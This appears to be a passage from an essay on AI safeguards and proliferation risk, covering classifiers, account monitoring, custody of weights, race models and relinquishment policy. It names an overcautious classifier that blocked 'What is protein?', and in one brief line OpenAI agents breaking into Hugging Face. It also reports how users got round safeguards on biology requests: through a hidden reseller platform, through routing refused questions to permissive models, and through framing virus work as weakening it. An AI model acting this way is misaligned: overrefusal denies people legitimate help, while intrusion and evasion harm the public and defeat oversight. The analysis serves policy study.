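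Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" set off the switch. In August the company rewrote the biology constitution, retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development. A classifier that needs little compute and raises few false alarms is therefore possible when the forbidden topic is small and well defined. Building one is much harder when the same question might come from a hospital or a weapons laboratory, or, in cybersecurity, from a defender like Hugging Face or an attacker.

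Anthropic responded by offering the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and the company offered it only to approved organisations, at first mainly ones that defend important software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same arrangement for the models that followed. This arrangement lets the company loosen the safeguards for one customer and tighten them for another without training a new model. It also shows that the safeguards are separable from the model, since Anthropic can lift them for some customers and leave them on for everyone else.

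### Watching the accounts

A classifier evaluates one conversation at a time, so the company has to monitor accounts to catch someone who spreads a project over many conversations or keeps coming back with new jailbreaks. Strictly speaking, monitoring isn't a built-in safeguard, because the company does it outside the model. But it is possible only because the model is closed, which lets the company control what it records and whom it cuts off. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts banned in the second half of 2025 at 1.45 million.

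The best evidence of what monitoring can find is a September 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases. The people involved were working scientists, and the company did not assert that any intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

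In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading the immune system. The application described the work as civilian, but the researchers planned to do it at a military institute. That mismatch led Anthropic to investigate and discover a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The classifier alone would have blocked the request without exposing the platform.

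Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on the stronger Claude models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weak models. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help with data and study design. This is probably the best result in the disclosure, because the safeguard kept the most capable models out of the research even though it didn't stop it.

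The classifiers did less well in the remaining cases. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

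Banning people had mixed results too. The operator of the secret platform was back within days. Anthropic also couldn't see the content of some of the platform's traffic, because it went through a service that kept no records. The company now keeps all traffic for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, which somewhat reduces its customers' privacy.

All of this comes from Anthropic, and nobody can say how many similar users it missed. Still, it is hard to see how else anyone would have learned of these five cases. CBS News points out that the discovery was possible partly because Claude is a closed system. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model in their own laboratories, there would have been no blocked request to start an investigation and no account to ban.

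### Custody of the weights

Keeping the weights on computers that the company controls is a safeguard by dependence, and the classifiers and the monitoring both require it. Anthropic used this control three days after it released Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got round some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so on 12 June it switched both models off for everybody.

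Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, since much weaker models could find the same software flaws. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

For supporters of built-in safeguards, this is close to ideal. Someone found a flaw, and the company withdrew the product from every user at once and fixed the flaw before bringing it back. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b. People who worry about governments controlling AI will draw a different lesson, because a single order cut off every user for nearly three weeks, including those it wasn't aimed at.

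### Why imperfect safeguards might be enough

The case for built-in safeguards depends on the most capable systems having safeguards, most people using those systems, and their developers noticing and correcting misuse. It doesn't require any model to be completely jailbreak-proof, which Anthropic says is probably impossible.

If the most capable systems have good safeguards, people who want to avoid them have to use a weaker system, as the bird flu researcher did. Most people have no reason to go elsewhere, and they get the safeguards automatically when they use the leading services. A careless business can't forget to install a classifier that runs on Anthropic's computers, or accidentally weaken it.

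That leaves the few people determined to do harm with the best models. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones needs nearly all of them to be right. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has the same 60% chance at each step, the chance of getting all the details for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model is only illustrative, and it understates the attacker's chances, since a real attacker could retry the failed steps or look up the missing details elsewhere. But it explains why developers worry so much more about universal jailbreaks than about the occasional bad answer.

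Every attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attacker. The one serious vulnerability in the final 2026 classifiers took its discoverer 30 hours to find. An attacker who repeatedly triggers the classifiers for that long may lose the account before finding anything, and the company may block a working jailbreak as soon as it sees it. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

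This is a good argument, and in at least one respect better than the one for replicators, because people have built these safeguards and spent thousands of hours attacking them. But nearly all of it assumes that the weights stay with the company. A copy of the weights would keep the effects of the training data and the refusals, but not the classifiers, monitoring or corrections, and refusals did little in Sharma and colleagues' comparison. Researchers are working on safeguards meant to survive release. A thief who copied Fable 5 would have the same underlying model as Mythos 5, without the classifiers or anyone's approval.

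A company's control of its own weights is not enough either if people can get similar help from another developer's model. After Anthropic's first round of bans, the operator of the secret platform changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. In another case from the same disclosure, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on AI models on its owner's premises, so the ban did not affect it.

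## The argument that someone will leave the safeguards out

Anthropic's bans could not reach other developers' models, and in general a safeguard protects people only from the systems that have it. The standard objection to built-in safeguards, that sooner or later somebody will have a dangerous system without them, depends on four claims:

1. The technology will spread to many people or organisations.
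2. At least one of them will omit the safeguards or remove them.
3. A single system without safeguards can do great harm.
4. Nothing else will prevent that harm.

If all four are true, good safeguards on everyone else's systems can only postpone the disaster. At least one is false for many ordinary technologies. Billions of people own kitchen knives, which have no safeguards, and some of those people are murderous, but nobody can destroy a city with a knife. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but only nine states have any. The worry about replicators and AI is that they might one day be as powerful as nuclear weapons and nearly as common as kitchen knives.

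### Spite and evasion

*Unbounding the Future* (1991) argued that if people were free to build anything they liked with molecular manufacturing, and designs for more and more components became available, someone would eventually combine the components into a dangerous replicator and release it, "if only out of sheer spite". The same chapter had just argued that a replicator able to live in the wild would be difficult, expensive and commercially pointless to build. Both claims can be true, because someone acting out of spite doesn't need to make a profit.

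The book gave this as a reason for regulation, which it said could delay such abuse, perhaps for a long time. The Foresight Institute's guidelines were more cautious about strict rules. They warned that treaties might put the United States and other rule-following countries at a disadvantage, since a 99.99% effective ban would leave nanotechnology to the other 0.01%.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If they stayed on 99.99% of the three million copies of gpt-oss-120b that people download each month, about 300 copies a month would still lose them. In one way this is worse than people evading a ban, because they would still have to build the technology, while each of those 300 copies already works. But both the 99.99% and the 300 are hypothetical, and the 300 copies are a serious problem only if the model is powerful enough to do harm with and some of their owners would do so, deliberately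 or through carelessness.

### Knowledge instead of plutonium

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, focused on the spread of dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually been large. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that individuals and small groups could do enormous damage if they knew how, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

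Self-replication would make the danger worse, because one replicator can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Joy also pointed out that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. When he reread *Engines of Creation*, he found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive.

Joy's forecast about nanotechnology was premature. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years, but 26 years later nobody has built one. His argument fits AI better, though not perfectly. Knowledge alone isn't enough to produce a leading model, but it may be enough to alter one that somebody else has paid to train. Joy's account is therefore more accurate about people who remove safeguards from an existing model than about people who build a model without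 them.

How far AI spreads in this sense depends on whether developers continue to publish weights. If open-weight models stay as close behind closed ones as they have been, keeping the leading models closed gives everyone less than a year to prepare for a model with the same abilities that anyone can alter.

### How many people have to cooperate

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one talented and well-funded group. A majority strategy needs most people or most countries to take part, as a vaccination campaign does, and building that support can take decades. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people don't cooperate. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable but noted that people still propose them.

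Whether most developers or all of them need to build in safeguards depends on how much harm a system without them can do. If no single system can cause a catastrophe by itself, and systems with safeguards can protect people from a few without them, it is enough for most developers to include safeguards. A law that required developers to report their safety methods and penalised those whose AIs did damage could then work without catching everyone. But if one system without safeguards can cause a global catastrophe, every developer has to include them.

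Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AIs designed not to improve themselves beyond a fixed point. If these AIs can neither defeat AIs without the limit nor prevent people from building them, they don't change the outcome. Researchers keep building one AI after another, which he compared to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up.

Yudkowsky thinks people have no more control over whether one defector can cause a catastrophe than over the speed of light. That seems too strong, because the damage depends partly on how well everyone else has prepared. A computer virus that cripples a hospital with old software may do nothing to one that has installed the latest updates.

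Yudkowsky thought the ace-of-clubs situation unlikely because he expected AI to improve in sharp jumps, so that the first system past some threshold might be able to prevent anyone from building a hostile rival. Safeguards would then be a local strategy, meaning that the first developer would have to get everything right at the first attempt, but it wouldn't matter if later developers were careless. So far, though, several companies have stayed close together, and no company's system has been able to stop the others. For now, safety therefore depends on whether a well-behaved majority is enough.

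### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Somebody who opposed the ban might have published the answer. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, bombs destroy many cities,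 people flee the others, and the authorities may execute anyone who has the forbidden materials.

A built-in safeguard could not have helped against easy nukes, because there is no manufacturer to install one and anyone who builds a bomb can leave it out. AI is different as long as training a capable model remains expensive, since nearly everyone who has such a model got it from a developer who could have built safeguards into it.

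The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or its international cooperation. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade. The danger comes partly from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good enough evidence to be confident that it is false.

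The more damage each person can do with a technology, the fewer people have to misuse it to destroy civilisation. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. But if it produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects that somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years. Weaker weapons could be just as devastating if they were so easy to make that hundreds of people each destroyed a city.

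A runaway replicator would belong with the germ, but today's open-weight AI models do not seem to. Many people have already removed the safeguards from these models, so that part of the argument is no longer a prediction. Some of the altered versions have caused serious harm, but none has caused a catastrophe. The doubtful claim is that a single model without safeguards could do harm on the scale Bostrom has in mind.

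The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. People often warn that technology lets ever smaller groups do more damage with bombs, poison, germs or hacking, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried that extreme but very unlikely cases make a bad basis for policy. Asking for the data is reasonable, but past trends are a poor guide to a sudden invention. In Bostrom's story, nobody could have predicted what was about to happen from a graph of bomb damage up to 1932.

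### The chance that somebody does it

Suppose that n people or organisations hold a dangerous technology, and that each has the same chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular holder does not cause one is 1 − p. Multiplying this by itself n times gives the chance that nobody does, so the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

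Here p is the chance that a holder lacks the safeguards, wants to do harm or blunders into it, and then succeeds, not just the chance that someone removes a safeguard.

If each holder has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk for that year is 1% with ten holders, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders, so 100 holders would also reach 63% after ten years. With a million holders, each one's yearly chance would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the total risk down to 1% a year.

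These figures make disaster look almost inevitable once enough people have the technology because they assume that each holder's risk is independent. But much of the uncertainty is about things that all the holders share. The technology may be incapable of causing the disaster, or ordinary defences may always stop it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is zero for everyone, and a 10% chance that it is 1% for everyone. The average is still one in a thousand, but the risk of disaster rises much less as the technology spreads.

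| Holders | Chance of disaster if p is 0.1% | Chance of disaster if p is either 0 or 1% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The risk in the last column can't exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody can cause the disaster. This limit holds only if either every holder can cause the disaster or none can. If instead one holder in ten had a 1% chance of causing it and the rest had none, 1,000 holders would include about 100 dangerous ones, and the risk would be back at 63%.

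Because the uncertainty is shared, a year without a disaster is also informative. If 1,000 people have had a technology for a year without a disaster, it is almost certainly incapable of causing one, on the assumptions of the last column. This is somewhat reassuring about the open-weight models people already have, but much less so about future models, which may be dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not. If each new generation had its own 10% chance of being dangerous, and 1,000 people held each one for a year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten generations would be about 65%.

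Bostrom uses a related argument to show why halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many such people it would take with a given future technology. It might be one, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the old number was enough and the new one isn't. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities cover five powers of ten, halving removes about 6% of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, persuading half the people who would misuse an AI model to leave its safeguards on might make little difference.

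### Motive and skill

Causing a disaster on purpose takes both the wish and the ability. Joy recalled the novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless murder and releases a plague in revenge. Joy remarked that it was lucky Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has the skill to make a suitable weapon, and that the skill is equally common among the 8,000. On average, fewer than one of them would have it. If help from an AI model without safeguards raised the proportion to one in 100, about 80 of them would have it.

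Technical skill and the desire to cause mass harm may not be independent. Years of scientific training usually give people colleagues and a career to lose, and a person consumed by hatred or delusion may be bad at a long technical project. There is some historical support for this. *Unbounding the Future* noted that nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it, and that governments had carried out the chemical attacks on Iraq's Kurds. The Foresight Institute's guidelines suggested that moral repugnance may have held back biological weapons, even though they are relatively easy to make.

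In 1995, four years after the book appeared, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The group had trained scientists and plenty of money. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. So people with the motive sometimes have considerable skill, although these groups did not have enough to do what they intended. Expert help from an AI model might supply the missing skill, which is one reason developers build models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

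Getting a model without safeguards takes no such skill, since a malicious person can download one that somebody else has altered.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Most people who leave out a safeguard probably don't want to hurt anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who want to avoid a disaster but skimp on safety because they also want to win the race.

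In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its AI avoids a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins and have no reason to cut precautions. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

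Suppose two teams have full enmity, each knows the other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team can win by reducing its own to just under 0.7, and it will, because it prefers a nearly 70% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions to 0.3, where the other team can't overtake it even by taking none. The more skilful team wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity in this example were half as great, the leader could take precautions of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

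Adding teams can increase the danger, because the best two teams out of ten are usually closer in skill than two teams chosen at random. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another. With full enmity and skill levels from 0 to 2, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
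| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. It occurs because a team that knows a rival is just behind it can tell exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, while a team that knows nobody's skill, not even its own, would be giving up safety for an uncertain advantage.

Newer models complicate this result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two findings are compatible because a team in a single race can use information about a rival to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas firms that have both slowed down need to know that neither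 is secretly speeding up. The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. This supports the 2013 result on the number of teams.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that a developer who ignores precautions gets caught. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and ignoring precautions makes a developer faster. If the careless developer is twice as fast, the careful one gets only a third of the market and also pays for the precautions. If the careless developer is caught, the careful one gets the whole market. A one-in-four chance of discovery would then give both the same share on average, though the careful developer would still have to pay for the precautions.

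Real people behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but raised the player's risk of losing their rewards, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Willingness to take risks did not fully explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also contributed. A company with a dangerous technology might have even less reason to hold back than these players, who risked only their own rewards, because it would impose much of the risk on other people.

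*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI with general human-level abilities isn't in a developer's own interest, because people may overestimate the rewards and because racing provokes the other side to race too. It rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If this is right, some developers might keep their safeguards once they understood their position better. But a developer who still believed it would gain by racing could leave them out and put pressure on the others to do the same.

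### Ten careful developers

A developer can also leave out a necessary safeguard through an honest mistake. Suppose ten developers each decide independently whether their systems need a particular safeguard. All the systems need it, but each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that theirs doesn't. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one leaves it out. If they had to decide by majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million.

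Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action determines the outcome, and in a large group that person has probably overestimated its benefits. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the easy-nukes story, the opponent of the ban who publishes the secret may honestly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

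The chance of a mistake rises with the number of developers, even if each new one is as careful as the first ten. With 50 developers, the chance that at least one leaves the safeguard out is 92%.

As before, these figures assume independence. If all ten developers relied on the same safety test, and the test had a 5% chance of misleading them, the chance that anyone left out the safeguard would fall from 40% to 5%, but if it happened, all ten would leave it out. This is an improvement if a single unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it could be worse if people need the systems with safeguards to protect them from the ones without.

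Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people be more reluctant to act alone when others with similar information disagree. This is good advice, especially for irreversible decisions such as publishing a model's weights. It shouldn't mean always deferring to the most cautious person, though. Some safeguards are needless, and few people would defend the one that was triggered when Fable 5's users asked what protein was.

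### What else might prevent the harm

Even if someone leaves the safeguards out, other people may notice in time. *Unbounding the Future* predicted that abuse of nanotechnology would probably be visible long before it was devastating, because political causes attract protesters before stone-throwers, and letter bombs come before car bombs. This is plausible for harms that grow gradually, as the misuse of AI image models has, but less so for a replicator or a germ, since the first successful release might also be the worst.

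A person with a dangerous design may also lack the means to use it. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and time, and may attract attention while getting them. Easy nukes would be so hard to stop partly because buying glass and batteries doesn't arouse suspicion.

A technology also doesn't have to remain dangerous forever. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one can close when people develop an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage. It therefore matters when a disaster happens, as well as whether one ever does. If 100 holders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year, the risk passes 50% after about seven years. If safeguards on most of the systems reduced the average chance to one in 10,000, it would take about 70 years. Someone might still leave the safeguards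 out and cause a disaster in the first year, but on average defenders would have much longer to prepare.

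## Two other policies: restricting access, and wide access with strong defences

If good safeguards only delay misuse, somebody has to decide how to use the extra time. Some people would use it to prevent most people from getting the technology. Others would let nearly everyone have it and build defences that can cope with the few who misuse it.

Both groups see some value in built-in safeguards. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More recommended Drexler's artificial fuels and Merkle's broadcast architecture as protection against accidents, but added that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse to use them. Joy, whose essay More was answering, had similar fears. More concluded that responsible people should develop nanotechnology faster, and Joy that nobody should develop the most dangerous kinds.

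### Relinquishment

Joy called this policy relinquishment, which means agreeing to give up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that leads to them. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. Creating these weapons would take an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States concluded it would be safer without them. Countries agreed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and another against chemical weapons in 1993.

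The same reasoning applies quite well to AI, because once a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The 1972 treaty is a less encouraging precedent for compliance, since the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

Joy thought relinquishment would be harder to verify for the new technologies than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear research divided fairly cleanly into civilian and military work, and a bomb test leaves radioactivity that other countries can measure. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics have no such division. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies and their computers on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke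 it.

More believed this was hopeless. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw practically no chance that six billion people would give up technologies that promised them cures, wealth and military power. If only the responsible countries gave them up, the irresponsible ones would have them to themselves.

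More also thought relinquishment was wrong, because it would stop research that could relieve much illness and poverty. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and could save them from hell. The same reasoning supports relinquishment if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but More disputed both assumptions.

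This dispute is partly about values. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, More would have rejected it, because he put the pursuit of knowledge and the chance to overcome human limits above safety. Few people would go that far, so his practical objections matter more.

### Bans, secrecy and modest rules

Drexler had tried a private form of relinquishment. According to *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), he at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead. He then realised that other people could have the same idea, and later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had already had it decades earlier.

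Reynolds, a law professor, compared three ways a government might regulate nanotechnology: ban it, reserve it for the military, or allow civilian research under modest rules. He thought a ban would run into four problems.

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, so people could do the last stage in secret. A broader ban would cover computer chips and much of biotechnology.
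- **Concealment.** Researchers mainly used computers and special microscopes, some of them homemade. Inspectors would have no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Honest researchers would need permission for anything close to the forbidden work, while dishonest ones would not ask.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of the research might leave a few rogue states with a monopoly, and everyone else without countermeasures.

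The last problem is the most serious, but it depends on who obeys the ban. Suppose 1,000 groups have a technology, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A ban that left only ten of them would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. But suppose ten of the groups are dangerous, with a 10% chance each, and the other 990 are harmless. The yearly risk is then about 65%, and a ban that only the harmless groups obeyed would not reduce it at all. If those groups had been working on defences, the ban would increase the risk.

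A military monopoly would at least leave one government able to respond to an attack. Reynolds illustrated its drawbacks with the American law on atomic secrets, which made some information secret from the moment anybody thought of it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that he had done some calculations on nuclear weapons in his own laboratory. He thought the results were probably secret, and asked for an approved safe to keep them in. He had no security clearance and could not get one, so it was illegal for him to know his own results, which threw the commission into turmoil.

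Reynolds feared that similar secrecy would drive nanotechnology underground, and that a classified programme would be more dangerous than a civilian one because fewer people would find its mistakes. Such a programme could also put officials in charge of cures for cancer and old age, which they might offer to their political supporters.

Reynolds preferred the approach that biologists had taken to genetic engineering in the 1970s. They paused their riskiest experiments, met to write safety guidelines, and then resumed work. Their guidelines became the National Institutes of Health guidelines, which the Foresight Institute later used as its model. The epidemics that critics had feared did not happen. Reynolds also considered licences for the riskiest devices, export controls and inherently safe designs, but he expected such designs to be better at preventing accidents than abuse.

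That is a problem for his proposal, because he considered abuse the main danger, and a terrorist is unlikely to care about professional guidelines. Reynolds answered that a profession with good values has thousands of members who may notice bad behaviour that officials would miss. He also thought very strict rules could be self-defeating. The US workplace safety agency's rules on toxic substances were so demanding that it had managed to control only ten substances.

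### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considered much stronger measures in the 2019 paper that introduced easy nukes. He discussed four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people closely enough to stop nearly any attack in advance, and governing the whole world effectively.

He did not expect much from the first two. Halting technology altogether would be very difficult and costly, and even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk only slightly. He did support differential technological development, a more modest form of relinquishment that slows down the most dangerous technologies and speeds up those that protect people. But if someone had already discovered an equivalent of easy nukes, slowing research would come too late, and only the policing and the global governance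 would offer general protection.

Bostrom illustrated what sufficiently good policing might involve by imagining that everyone had to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would monitor the recordings live and alert a human officer if the wearer seemed to be making a weapon. The officer could ask the wearer to explain, or send the police. Global governance would also be necessary, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter the person who destroyed everyone else. Global governance might also restrain governments, for instance if a new weapon gave each side a strong reason to attack first.

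Bostrom did not recommend introducing freedom tags now. He acknowledged that they could help make a tyranny permanent, which might itself be a catastrophe. But he thought there might be too little time to create the system after a sufficiently dangerous technology was discovered, so he saw a case for developing the capacity in advance. This is the strongest part of his argument and also the most alarming, since a government with that capacity may use it for other purposes.

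More had predicted in 2000 that enforcing relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also replying to Joy, warned that people who exaggerate a threat may respond to it cruelly. Their example was the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected the population to double every 25 years while the food supply grew by only a fixed amount each time. He calculated that after 200 years there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold and farmers kept up, but his calculation helped justify the harsh English Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

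Bostrom could reply that his measures are for a world that does contain something like easy nukes, where most people might prefer a freedom tag to the destruction of their city. But a government would probably have to decide on these measures before anyone knew whether it was in that world.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something close to relinquishment for AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several leading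 AI companies endorsed the bill, though it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

If nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than humans, its developer's good intentions do not help much, and the safest thing is not to build it. The bill's supporters can therefore make their case without arguing about whether people will remove the safeguards.

The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence changed their definition of it within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, "or can easily be modified" to do so. Under that definition, a developer could not make a banned system legal by adding an easily removed safeguard. On the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill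 to Ban AI Superintelligence* gave a narrower definition, covering AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Casar stressed that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile commentary on the early version, says those traits included the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had already shown that ability when they broke into Hugging Face. Reynolds described this problem of definition, in which a ban broad enough to cover dangerous systems may also cover useful ones. The sponsors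 could answer that a ban is overdue if products on sale already have these abilities.

The other main objection is that American law does not apply in China. RedState quotes Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, who thought China was unlikely to stop if the United States did. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has testified to the Senate, found some parts of the proposal defensible but called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad. The two countries might be safer if both stopped, but that would take an agreement between them. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence.

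### Chips, distillation and testing

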